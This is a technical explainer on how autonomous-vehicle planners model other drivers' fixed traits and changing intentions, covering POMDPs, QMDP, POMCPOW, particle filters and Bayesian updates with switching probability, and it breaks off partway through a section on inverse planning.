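# How self-driving cars plan around the changing intentions of human drivers

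## What a planner needs to know about other drivers

In an automated car, or self-driving car, software controls the steering, acceleration and braking. The software usually works in four successive stages. Perception uses data from cameras and other sensors to model where the lanes run, where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving. Prediction forecasts how those vehicles will move over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory for the automated car, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering and pedal commands.

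The most common way to join separate prediction and planning modules is to run prediction first and feed its output to the planner, according to the review by Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving Systems*. Their notation shows what this order leaves out. Prediction estimates a probability distribution

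$$P(Y \mid X, I)$$

where $X$ is the past motion of all the vehicles in the scene, $I$ is the map and the state of the traffic lights, and $Y$ is the future motion of the other vehicles. What the automated car is about to do appears nowhere in the formula. The planner receives $Y$ as a given and looks for a trajectory that stays clear of it.

Building a car this way lets engineers develop and test each module alone. *CoPlanner* (2025) acknowledges that the separation simplifies engineering, even though the planner it describes drops the strict order. The separation does little harm on a quiet road, where other drivers would do much the same whatever the automated car did, but it causes problems when their actions depend on the car's.

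### Merging into a dense lane

Suppose an automated car is on a ramp that ends in 150 metres. The lane it has to join is a slow queue, and the gaps between the cars are too short to enter. It can merge only if the driver just behind the spot where it would go in (the "lane driver") drops back to make room. She may do that, or she may move closer to the car ahead.

A predict-first system forecasts that the driver in the lane will keep following the car ahead, since drivers in queues mostly do. Every path into the lane then crosses a predicted path, so the planner rejects them all and the car stops at the end of the ramp. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies this failure, called the "freezing robot problem", in robots moving among pedestrians. Past a certain crowd density, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging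 in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) describes the same deadlock for cars that rely on right-of-way rules and treat other drivers as moving objects.

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) argues that no improvement in forecast accuracy would help. In the merge, even a perfect forecast of what the lane driver does while the automated car stays on the ramp is the wrong forecast for what that driver does if the car starts to move over.

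Human drivers open a gap by nudging towards the lane they want, which makes the car behind slow down. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, contrasts this effect with the industry's habit of treating people as moving obstacles. Traffic rules forbid a collision during a lane change in congestion but do not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to create the gap (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*), so drivers rely on custom.

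Reversing the order of the two modules produces the opposite fault. If the software fixes the car's plan first and then forecasts how everyone will respond, it can predict that the lane driver will brake because the plan leaves her no other way to avoid a crash. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, in general, forecasts that depend on the car's own plan lead to more aggressive driving, while forecasts that ignore it lead to more passive driving. To merge, the planner needs a separate forecast for each manoeuvre it is considering, and each forecast must leave the lane driver's response uncertain.

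In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig and colleagues tested how much it matters whether forecasts of other drivers respond to the car's own plan, by changing only the predictor in their planner. On 30 simulated lane changes in light to heavy traffic, the planner scored 89.07 out of 100 with forecasts that responded to its plan and 4.36 points lower with forecasts that did not. The loss came from slower progress along the route, and neither version caused a collision. On a second benchmark, selected for general difficulty, the difference was negligible (0.14 points in favour of the forecasts that did not respond). Thirty scenarios is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the view that ignoring other drivers' reactions makes a car drive too cautiously, and only where those reactions matter.

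An earlier paper from an overlapping group, *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2025), complicates this. It gave existing planners the true future motion of the surrounding traffic, and they drove no better. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when it had the correct forecast but avoided him when it used its own inaccurate one. Many of the learned planners also generated poor candidate manoeuvres, and an accurate forecast cannot help a planner choose a manoeuvre it has not generated. In a scene that required several lane changes, these planners did not propose even one.

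Both studies use benchmarks derived from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. In its reactive mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. Such a car will slow for an automated car that has moved in ahead of it. But the formula doesn't represent a driver who considers letting a car in and then decides against it, so a good score in this test is weak evidence that a planner can handle one.

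### Traits and intentions

Cameras and radar can measure the lane driver's position and speed. The planner does not know her hidden state, which is everything about her that affects her behaviour but that sensors cannot measure. Hidden state has two components.

In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) sorted 200 published driver models and distinguished drivers' intentions from their traits. An intention is what a driver is trying to do at the moment, such as yield, go first or change lanes, and it can change within seconds. Traits affect how she does it, and include preferred speed, following distance, politeness and skill. They last, so a planner can treat them as constant for the length of an encounter.

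A driver's intention can change while their temperament stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because timid drivers usually yield to a merging car and aggressive ones usually don't. But a timid driver may not yield if she is afraid to brake with a lorry close behind her, or if she hasn't noticed the ramp. An aggressive driver may wave the automated car in if he sees that the queue ahead has stopped and that leaving a gap won't delay him.

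Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, simulated a junction where a driver's trait does not fully determine whether the driver yields. Each driver is conservative or aggressive with equal probability. Conservative drivers yield with probability 0.9 and aggressive drivers with probability 0.1. A planner that identified every trait correctly but predicted intentions from trait alone would therefore still be wrong in one encounter out of ten. The trait is also hard to infer from speed, because the average desired speeds of the four kinds of driver (conservative or aggressive, yielding or not) all lie between 8.4 and 9.0 metres per second.

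Li and colleagues draw the driver's intention once, at the start of each episode, and keep it fixed, but real drivers can change their minds. A driver already in the lane may slow down to make room, hear a horn behind her and close the gap again in the time the automated car needs to start its move. A planner that treated the first sign of slowing as proof of a cooperative driver would pull out into a closing gap.

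Brown and colleagues note that most motion predictors hold each driver's traits and intentions fixed throughout the forecast, so they leave out such reversals. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) makes the same simplification for merging. Its planner estimates a hidden "cooperation level" for each car on the main road and assumes that the level never changes. The paper leaves drivers who change their behaviour during the scene to future work.

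### What watching can settle

Observation can reduce only some of a planner's uncertainty about other drivers. Uncertainty that more information can reduce is called epistemic, and the rest is called aleatory. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, concede that much of the uncertainty in driving is aleatory for practical purposes, such as the small random variation in how hard a person presses the pedal. They add noise of that kind to every simulated driver's acceleration. But they class uncertainty about other drivers' hidden state as epistemic. For example, a driver prefers a particular following distance, and a planner could get a fair idea of it by watching her for a minute.

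How a planner classifies uncertainty changes how the car drives. Sunberg and Kochenderfer built one planner that treated all the uncertainty as aleatory, as if each driver's character were drawn at random again at every time step. Observing other drivers can't help such a planner, because it assumes that anything it learns about them will be out of date by the next step. In simulation, it was too cautious. Another planner, which assumed that every driver was average, was overconfident and caused many unsafe situations.

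Changing intentions are hard to plan around in large part because they involve two kinds of uncertainty. The lane driver either means to yield now or doesn't, and her movements are evidence of which. But the planner has to treat a change of mind over the next two seconds as a matter of chance. Evidence about intentions therefore goes out of date in a way that evidence about traits does not, so the planner has to keep observing her and give less weight to what it saw earlier. How much less depends on the switching probability, which is the modelled chance that an intention changes from one time step to the next.

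### The merge as a POMDP

The usual mathematical model for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a decision-maker who acts repeatedly, whose actions affect what happens next, and who sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. The version that Sunberg and Kochenderfer use has seven parts, $(S, A, T, R, O, Z, \gamma)$, and the merge includes an example of each.

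| Part | Meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, states | Every way the situation could be | Positions and speeds of the cars, plus the lane driver's traits and current intention |
| $A$, actions | What the automated car can do | Brake, hold speed, accelerate, edge towards the lane, move in |
| $T(s' \mid s, a)$, transitions | Probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ | How likely the lane driver is to slow if the car edges over, and how likely she is to change her mind |
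| $R(s, a, s')$, rewards | A score for each step | A gain for merging before the ramp ends, a penalty for a crash or for forcing someone to brake hard |
| $O$, observations | What the sensors can report | Measured positions and speeds, with no entry for intention |
| $Z(o \mid s, a, s')$, observation model | Probability of each sensor report, given the state and action before it and the state that followed | The spread of measurement error around the true positions and speeds |
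| $\gamma$, discount | A number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | How much a merge in ten seconds is worth next to a merge now |

In the row for transitions, the action $a$ appears inside $T$, so the lane driver's next move can depend on what the automated car does. This corrects the fault in the predict-first chain. The full description of a real problem can be fairly short. For a left turn across traffic, Li and colleagues use three actions (target speeds of 0, 1 and 4.5 metres per second), a reward of 2 for completing the turn, a penalty of 2 for a collision and a very small bonus for speed.

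Since the planner never sees the full state, it works from a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, given everything observed so far. In the merge, the important part of the belief may be a single number, say a 70% chance that the lane driver intends to yield. The planner updates this number using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, raising it when the driver slows and lowering it when she closes the gap.

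A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. One possible policy for the merge is to stay on the ramp while yielding looks unlikely, edge over while the matter is open, and move in once it is nearly certain. The value of a policy $\pi$, starting from a belief $b$, is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi}(b) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

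Here $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps for a car that starts with belief $b$ and follows $\pi$ throughout, and $E$ is the average over everything that might happen. Solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest value. For problems of realistic size, planners can only approximate this policy.

A planner uses its belief about whether the lane driver will yield to decide whether to merge. In an example with invented rewards, a clean merge is worth 1, moving in on a driver who does not yield is worth −20, and giving up is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the driver yields, moving in now is worth $p - 20(1 - p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. At Li and colleagues' junction, a conservative driver yields with probability 0.9, so even if the planner is certain that the driver is conservative, moving in is worth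 −1.1 and giving up is better. To raise $p$ above 95%, the planner needs evidence of what this driver intends to do this time, such as seeing her drop back.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer planned using only drivers' traits and, as they note in their conclusion, left out changing intentions. They suggest that planning over intentions would probably be more powerful because it would allow "sophisticated interaction and communication" between automated cars and people. This conjecture raises three questions. The first is how a planner can track an intention that may change while the car is acting on it. The second is whether tracking intentions permits real communication, in which the car uses its movement to ask the lane driver something and she answers with hers, or only somewhat better guessing. The third is whether anyone can learn the necessary models from traffic recordings, which show where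 every car went but not what its driver meant to do.

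## Planning with fixed driver traits

It helps to know how much a planner gains from estimating fixed traits before adding changing intentions. Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured this gain in simulation in *Improving Automated Driving Through POMDP Planning With Human Internal States* (2022), the journal version of their 2020 paper. They gave the same driving problem to several planners, ranging from one that treats every other driver as average to one that is given every driver's exact traits. The difference in performance between those two is roughly the most that estimating traits could gain, and the planners in between show how much of that gain a car can get by watching other drivers.

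### The task and the simulated drivers

The automated car has to make three lane changes within 1,000 metres on a busy freeway, a distance it covers in 30 seconds at 33 metres per second. Each lane change takes 1.5 seconds, so the hard part is finding gaps. Every 0.75 seconds the planner picks one of up to ten actions. Nine combine a speed choice (slower, same, faster) with a lane choice (left, right, stay), and the tenth is a braking action that depends on the car ahead.

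Each simulated driver follows two formulas containing eight adjustable numbers, and those numbers are the driver's traits. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets her acceleration:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is her speed, $g$ is the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ is how fast she is closing on it. On an empty road she accelerates at up to $a$, and her acceleration falls to zero as she reaches her desired speed $v_0$. The last term makes her brake when $g$ falls well below her desired gap $g^*$, which is the sum of a minimum distance $g_0$, a time gap $T$ multiplied by her speed, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on her comfortable deceleration $b$.

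The second formula, MOBIL (short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change"), decides when she changes lane herself. It first rules out any change that would force the car behind her in the new lane to brake harder than a limit, $b_{\text{safe}}$. She then changes lane if

$$(\tilde A_c - A_c) + p\left[(\tilde A_n - A_n) + (\tilde A_o - A_o)\right] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

where $A$ is a car's acceleration if she stays and $\tilde A$ its acceleration if she moves. The subscripts stand for her own car ($c$), the car that would be behind her after the change ($n$) and the car behind her now ($o$). The politeness $p$ is the weight she gives to the other two. Suppose a lane change would gain her 0.5 m/s² and cost the new follower the same amount. A driver with $p = 1$ stays where she is, and a driver with $p = 0$ goes.

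| Trait | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap $T$ (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum distance $g_0$ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration $a$ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration $b$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness $p$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking limit $b_{\text{safe}}$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
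| Lane-change threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The values come from *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008), with small adjustments that put the normal driver exactly halfway between the timid and aggressive drivers. For example, an aggressive driver's acceleration is about 3 m/s² in the 2008 source and 2 m/s² in the study. Each trait of a simulated driver can take any value between the timid and aggressive extremes, with equal probability, so drivers are not limited to the three types.

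These numbers matter to a planner because they can determine whether a manoeuvre is safe. If the automated car moves in 22 metres ahead of a driver when both are doing 25 m/s, the IDM formula gives braking of 0.9 m/s² for an aggressive driver, 3.6 for a normal driver and 4.5 for a timid driver. Sunberg and Kochenderfer count any braking above 4 m/s² as unsafe, so this manoeuvre is unsafe only in front of the timid driver.

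In the same case, the model oddly makes the aggressive driver the easiest to cut in front of, because she accepts a short gap. IDM does not represent a driver who speeds up to shut the car out. Neither formula makes a driver open a gap for a car that is still in the next lane, because politeness affects only her own lane changes. The model therefore cannot represent the lane driver in the merge, who might drop back or close up.

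The planner earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target lane in time. It loses $\lambda$ at every step in which any car, including its own, brakes too hard, and another $\lambda$ if any car drops below 15 m/s. A larger $\lambda$ makes the planner more careful. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8 produces a curve for each planner of success rate against the rate of unsafe runs. One planner is better than another if it succeeds more often at the same rate of unsafe runs.

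### Five planners and an upper bound

All the planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and mostly tries the actions that have turned out well so far. For each decision, they simulate 1,000 futures of up to 40 steps, or 30 seconds. Speeds and positions vary continuously, so without a limit, nearly every simulation would add a new branch and the tree would become too wide to search far ahead. A technique called double progressive widening limits the number of branches. With the study's settings, even an action tried 1,000 times would lead to only about nine different outcomes.

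The planners differ in how they handle traits.

- The "assume normal" planner gives every driver the middle column of the table.
- The naive planner is the one from the previous section that redraws every driver's traits at each step.
- The mean-state planner estimates traits from observation, then plans as if its average estimate were exactly right.
- QMDP keeps the whole range of estimates, works out how good each action would be for each possible set of traits, and averages the results.
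- POMCPOW also keeps the whole range, and its simulated futures include the car's own continuing uncertainty.

An all-knowing planner, which receives the true traits of every driver, supplies the upper bound.

Planning with a driver's average traits can lead to a bad decision even when the average is correct. Suppose that, given the evidence, the driver behind the gap is equally likely to be timid or aggressive. Her average traits match those of the normal driver, who would brake at 3.6 m/s² in the 22-metre case. The mean-state planner therefore predicts no penalty and moves into the gap. QMDP evaluates the two possibilities separately and calculates a 50% chance of hard braking.

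### Estimating traits with a particle filter

The mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all get their estimates from a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large collection of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a complete set of traits for one driver. The filter runs separately for each car, with 5,000 particles when it estimates all eight traits. At each time step it does the following:

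1. It draws a new collection of particles from the old one, picking those with higher weights more often.
2. It runs the driver formulas forward one step for each particle, with some random noise, to predict the car's next speed and lane.
3. It compares each prediction with what the car did and gives the particle a new weight.

The weight is

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{2\,|v' - \hat v'|}{c}\right)$$

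where $v'$ is the observed speed, $\hat v'$ is the predicted speed and $c$ sets the width of the noise. A particle that predicted the wrong lane has its weight multiplied by 0.05. After a few steps, the surviving particles are mostly sets of traits that would explain how the driver has behaved.

Some driver traits are easier to infer from ordinary driving than others. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) explain that simulated cars spend most of their time near their desired speed, so the filter can estimate that speed easily. The traits that govern how a driver will react to the automated car are much harder to estimate, and they matter most for planning.

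How much this matters depends on whether the traits are correlated. If fast drivers are also impolite and tolerate short gaps, a planner can infer the other traits from a driver's speed. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore simulated three populations. In the first, the eight traits were independent, and in the second, a single "aggressiveness" number determined all eight. The third fell in between, with a correlation parameter of 0.75. Each trait had the same range in the first two populations, so any difference in results between them came from the correlation.

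### Why QMDP never pays for information

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed QMDP as a cheap approximation to a full POMDP solution. Let $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ be the total reward the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on knows the full state, hidden parts included. QMDP averages this over the belief $b$ and picks the action with the highest result:

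$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \; E_{s\sim b}\left[Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)\right]$$

The formula accounts for uncertainty about the current step but assumes that this uncertainty will be gone by the next step, whatever the car does. It therefore assigns no extra value to an action for revealing information.

The merge example from the previous section shows the consequence. A clean merge is worth 1, giving up is worth 0, and moving in at once is worth −1.1 on average when the driver has a 90% chance of yielding. Here we assume that she will not change her mind, and we give the car two more options. It can edge towards the lane, which lowers the value by 0.05 but reveals whether she will yield, or it can wait, which has no effect on the value but doesn't reveal her intention.

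Edging is the right choice. It carries a penalty of 0.05, but it lets the car merge in the 90% of cases where the driver yields and give up in the rest, for an average score of 0.85. Waiting reveals nothing about whether she will yield, and without that information the car can do no better than give up, which scores 0. But QMDP values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes the car is about to learn, without any penalty, whether she will yield. It values edging at 0.85, so the car waits. At the next step the belief is still 90%, so the values are the same and the car waits again.

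*Online Algorithms for POMDPs with Continuous State, Action, and Observation Spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2018) traces this error to the way a search tree stores simulated observations. Two simulated drivers almost never end up at exactly the same speed, so each simulated observation gets its own branch with only one simulated driver in it. Further down that branch, the search treats the driver's traits as known. The paper proves that a slightly modified version of the algorithm from the 2017 experiment converges to the QMDP values, so running it longer does not correct the error. POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) avoids the error by putting many simulated drivers into each branch and weighting them by how likely each was to have produced the observation. The search therefore carries realistic uncertainty about the driver's traits into later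 steps.

The clearest demonstration is a toy problem called Light Dark, in which an agent on a number line has to stop at 0 but can measure its position accurately only near 10. An agent using QMDP heads straight for where it estimates 0 to be and scores −6.4 on average. An agent using POMCPOW first moves away from 0 to measure its position near 10, then comes back, and scores 56.1 on average.

On a freeway, other drivers reveal something about their traits just by driving, and the car can observe it without a detour. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that QMDP can work surprisingly well despite its false assumption, and one would expect it to do so in the lane-change problem.

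### How much estimating traits was worth

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each point on each curve. Compared with the two planners that make no estimates, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%, depending on whether it was tuned for safety or for reaching the target lane. The "assume normal" planner often reached the target lane because it was overconfident, whereas the overcautious naive planner reached it in at most 80% of runs at any setting.

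The gaps between the three planners that estimate traits depended on how strongly the traits were correlated. When a single number fixed all the traits, the three performed about equally well and came close to the all-knowing planner. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW did much better than QMDP, which did much better than the mean-state planner, but all three fell well short of the all-knowing planner. Results for the partly correlated population were in between.

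The mean-state planner used the one-number aggressiveness filter in every population, even when drivers' traits were independent and no such number existed, because it drove better with that filter than with the full one. Its gap to QMDP for independent traits therefore reflects both a cruder estimate and a cruder use of it. The choice of filter does not inflate QMDP's lead, because it helped the weaker planner.

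In the 2017 experiment, the car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost of four lanes as fast as it could, with 500 simulations per setting. With independent traits and an allowance of one hard-braking event for every two runs, the all-knowing planner took 9.0 seconds less than the "assume normal" baseline, a 50% reduction. When the car instead had to cross in an average of ten seconds, perfect knowledge halved the hard braking. The best realistic planner, an ancestor of POMCPOW, closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the all-knowing planner. A planner that used only its single most likely guess barely beat the baseline.

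Given the 2018 proof, that predecessor probably behaved much like QMDP. If so, a planner can get about half the benefit of knowing drivers' traits without ever choosing actions to learn them.

The benefit on a real road therefore depends on how strongly real drivers' traits are correlated, which neither experiment measures. Sunberg and colleagues call perfect correlation "rather unrealistic" and ask for detailed study of the driver population.

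Raising the penalty on unsafe events at one point made the runs less safe for the mean-state planner with independent traits and for the "assume normal" planner in the partly correlated population. This is probably because a higher penalty makes the car hesitate and stay on the road longer, so it meets more of the situations that the planner's faulty model does not predict. Hard braking per kilometre still fell as the penalty rose.

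### When the planner's assumptions about traits are wrong

In the main experiments, the planner was given the true distribution of traits in the population. Sunberg and Kochenderfer then tested it with incorrect distributions. Assuming the wrong correlation between traits hurt performance only modestly, but assuming the wrong range could hurt it much more.

They widened or narrowed the range of each trait around its normal value while the planner went on assuming the original range. When they doubled the range, for example, desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planner expected 1.0 to 2.0. When drivers varied more than the planner expected, its performance fell considerably, both in absolute terms and relative to the all-knowing planner. When they varied less, its performance barely fell. They conclude that a designer who is unsure how much drivers vary should overestimate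 the variation.

Widening the range of driver traits is sound advice for handling unusual drivers, but it doesn't help with inconsistent ones. A wider range adds particles for very timid and very aggressive drivers, but each particle still represents a driver whose traits stay constant.

### Limits of the experiment

Crashes are impossible in these simulations. IDM and MOBIL never produce a collision by themselves, and the software deletes any action of the automated car that would lead to one. The car always keeps enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes at the physical limit of 8 m/s². Sunberg and Kochenderfer defend this by arguing that a real car would probably have a separate crash-prevention system beneath its planner, and that drivers' behaviour in a crash is hard to model. Both points are reasonable, but halving the rate of unsafe situations means fewer runs with hard braking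 or very slow cars, not half as many crashes.

A more serious limit is that the simulated drivers obey the same formulas that the planner uses to predict them, so the filter only has to estimate eight numbers in those formulas. The tests with wrong ranges and correlations change only those numbers, so they provide little evidence about drivers who follow some other rule. The planner also measures every position and speed perfectly. The authors call the driver model the main weakness of the work, since researchers developed IDM and MOBIL to reproduce overall traffic flow. *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction* (2022) argues more generally that hand-written models such as IDM are easy to interpret but often too simple for real driving.

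Later work from Kochenderfer's laboratory at Stanford mends one of the omissions. The drivers in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* can make room before the merging car arrives, through a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. A driver starts to treat the merging car as the one in front of her if

$$\text{TTM}_{\text{merging}} < c \times \text{TTM}_{\text{driver}}$$

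where TTM is the time each car needs to reach the merge point. If the merging car is 4 seconds away and she is 5 seconds away, she yields when $c$ is above 0.8. Seeing her yield therefore tells the planner only that $c$ lies somewhere above 0.8, which is why its estimates stop short of the true value even after it has correctly worked out what she will do.

The paper ran 500 merges for each strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with a driver who ignored the merging car. A planner that always assumed cooperation caused hard braking in 65.2% of the merges with the uncooperative driver. The planner that estimated $c$ caused none, but neither did a planner that always assumed the driver would not cooperate. With cooperative drivers, this last planner also merged sooner, because it sped up to get into the gap ahead. The cars' starting speeds were chosen to force a conflict, which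 may explain why assuming no cooperation had so little downside. The results are good evidence against assuming that people will yield, but they only weakly support estimating people's cooperation over assuming they won't yield.

In all these experiments, each driver's traits stay fixed. In the 2017 simulation, a driver who has started a lane change also cannot turn back. The merging study adds a random nudge of up to 0.05 to each particle's cooperation level at every step, to stop the particles from becoming identical. These nudges would let the estimate follow a driver who slowly became less cooperative. But through nudges alone, a particle needs at least 20 steps to go from full cooperation to none, so they would help little when a driver suddenly changes her mind.

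### The authors' case for intentions

Sunberg and colleagues ended the 2017 paper by noting that real drivers change their behaviour over time and in response to events, and that planning around a driver's specific intentions might bring more benefit than modelling such changes in driving style. In *Efficiency and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles through Planning with Uncertainty*, a summary of his doctoral plans, Sunberg called the trait experiments a "first round" and promised to study "dynamic intentions as hidden states" before his thesis defence. The abstract of his thesis, *Safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles through planning with uncertainty* (2018), lists the work on hidden states in general terms, along with a way of combining approximate planners with trusted safety rules in drones, a software package, and POMCPOW. It does not mention changing intentions or learning models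 of them from data. The later journal study still lists the absence of changing intentions as a weakness.

The authors do not spell out why planning over intentions would allow the richer communication they predict, but the mathematics suggests a reason. Write $\theta$ for a driver's traits, $m$ for her current intention, $q$ for the positions and speeds of the cars and $u$ for the automated car's action. In a trait model, the hidden state never moves:

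$$\theta' = \theta$$

The automated car can make a driver brake by pulling in front of her, and it can learn about $\theta$ from how she does it, but nothing it does will alter $\theta$. An intention has a transition rule of its own:

$$P(m' \mid m, \theta, q, u)$$

Because $u$ appears in this rule, the car's movement can change what the driver intends to do. For example, if the car edges towards the lane, a driver who was going to close the gap might decide to let it in. A planner with such a rule can look for actions that change the driver's intention, which it couldn't do if it modelled only fixed traits.

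This argument is about what the model can express. The experiments don't show how much a car would gain from it, and the gain might be small if drivers rarely change their minds or if their changes have little to do with the automated car. The paper's method could measure this in simulation, since it needs only a traffic simulator and a planner that knows the hidden state. But the upper bound would be harder to define, because a planner told every driver's intention at the start may be wrong two seconds later, while traits stay the same for the whole run. The simulation would also need a rule for how intentions change, which IDM and MOBIL don't contain.

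## Tracking an intention that can change

The simplest version of the transition rule for intentions, $P(m' \mid m, \theta, q, u)$, leaves out the driver's traits $\theta$, the traffic situation $q$ and the automated car's action $u$. The switching probability is then a constant, $\varepsilon$.

### The update, step by step

The lane driver at the merge either intends to yield or doesn't, and $b$ is the planner's probability that she does. Each time the sensors detect a new motion $o$, the planner revises $b$ as follows.

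1. Predict. It allows for a change of mind since the last step:
$$\bar b = (1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon\,(1-b)$$
2. Weight. It multiplies the probability of each intention by how well that intention explains the new motion:
$$w_Y = P(o \mid \text{yield})\,\bar b, \qquad w_N = P(o \mid \text{not yield})\,(1-\bar b)$$
3. Normalise. It rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1:
$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_Y}{w_Y + w_N}$$

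With more than two intentions, the same steps give

$$b_t(m') = \frac{P(o_t \mid m')\,\sum_m P(m' \mid m)\,b_{t-1}(m)}{\sum_{m''} P(o_t \mid m'')\,\sum_m P(m'' \mid m)\,b_{t-1}(m)}$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero removes the prediction step, leaving Bayes' rule for something that never changes. The particle filter for traits approximates this calculation.

Suppose yielding and not yielding start out equally likely, and the lane driver drops back a little at each of the next five observations. Each observation is four times as likely if she means to yield as if she doesn't. Then she changes her mind, and each later observation is four times as likely if she doesn't mean to yield.

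| Observations so far | Belief in yielding, no switching | Belief in yielding, 5% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for yielding | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 for | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 for | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 5 for, 1 against | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| 5 for, 2 against | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| 5 for, 3 against | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A planner that assumes the driver's intention never switches in effect counts the observations on each side, so it takes five contrary observations to bring its belief back to 50%. In the earlier merge example, moving in was worthwhile above a probability of about 95%. This planner's belief is still above that threshold after two contrary observations, so it would send the car into a gap that the driver is already closing. With 5% switching, the belief falls below the threshold at the first contrary observation.

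The difference comes from the prediction step, which keeps pulling the belief away from certainty. At 5% switching, the belief cannot rise above 0.983 however long a run of four-to-one evidence lasts, so a little contrary evidence can reverse it.

Allowing for switching also causes more false alarms. Suppose the four-to-one ratio arises because a yielding driver drops back at 80% of observations and a non-yielding driver at 20%. Then one in five observations of a steadily yielding driver will wrongly suggest that the driver is not yielding. One such observation lowers the planner's belief that the driver is yielding from 98% to 78%, and it takes two more favourable observations to raise it above 95% again. The planner that doesn't allow for switching barely reacts to the same observation.

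Long forecasts also lose confidence. If the planner looks $k$ steps ahead with no new observations, its belief becomes

$$b_k = \tfrac12 + \left(b - \tfrac12\right)(1-2\varepsilon)^k$$

The predicted probability of yielding falls from 0.98 to 0.78 after five steps and 0.67 after ten, while without switching it stays at 0.999. If the merge takes five steps, the chance that the driver yields throughout is 0.98 × 0.95⁵, or about 76%. A car that required a 95% chance would never merge, even if the driver was clearly making room. Real drivers are presumably less likely to stop yielding once another car is halfway into their lane, which a constant $\varepsilon$ can't represent.

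The right value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the time step. At 5% per step, an intention lasts 20 steps on average, which is ten seconds if the planner updates every half second but only two seconds if it updates every tenth of a second. If an engineer speeds up the updates without lowering $\varepsilon$, past observations stop influencing the planner's estimate sooner. Fast updates also cause a second problem, because the filter counts two observations a tenth of a second apart as separate evidence even though they are nearly identical.

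### Inverse planning

The weighting step requires $P(o \mid m)$, the probability of the observed motion under each intention. One way to estimate it is to work out what a sensible driver with that intention would do, then check how closely the observed motion matches. This is called inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out the actions.

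Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people read one another this way. Their model assumes a noisily rational agent, who picks an action with a probability that rises with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\right)$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for someone pursuing goal $g$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent chooses high-value actions. Bayes' rule then turns a sequence of actions into a probability for each goal. The study compared four versions of this model. The first fixed the goal for the whole journey. The second let the goal change after any action, with switching probability $\gamma$. The third allowed a subgoal on the way to a final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the most recent move, which is equivalent to assuming that the goal may change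 arbitrarily after every action.

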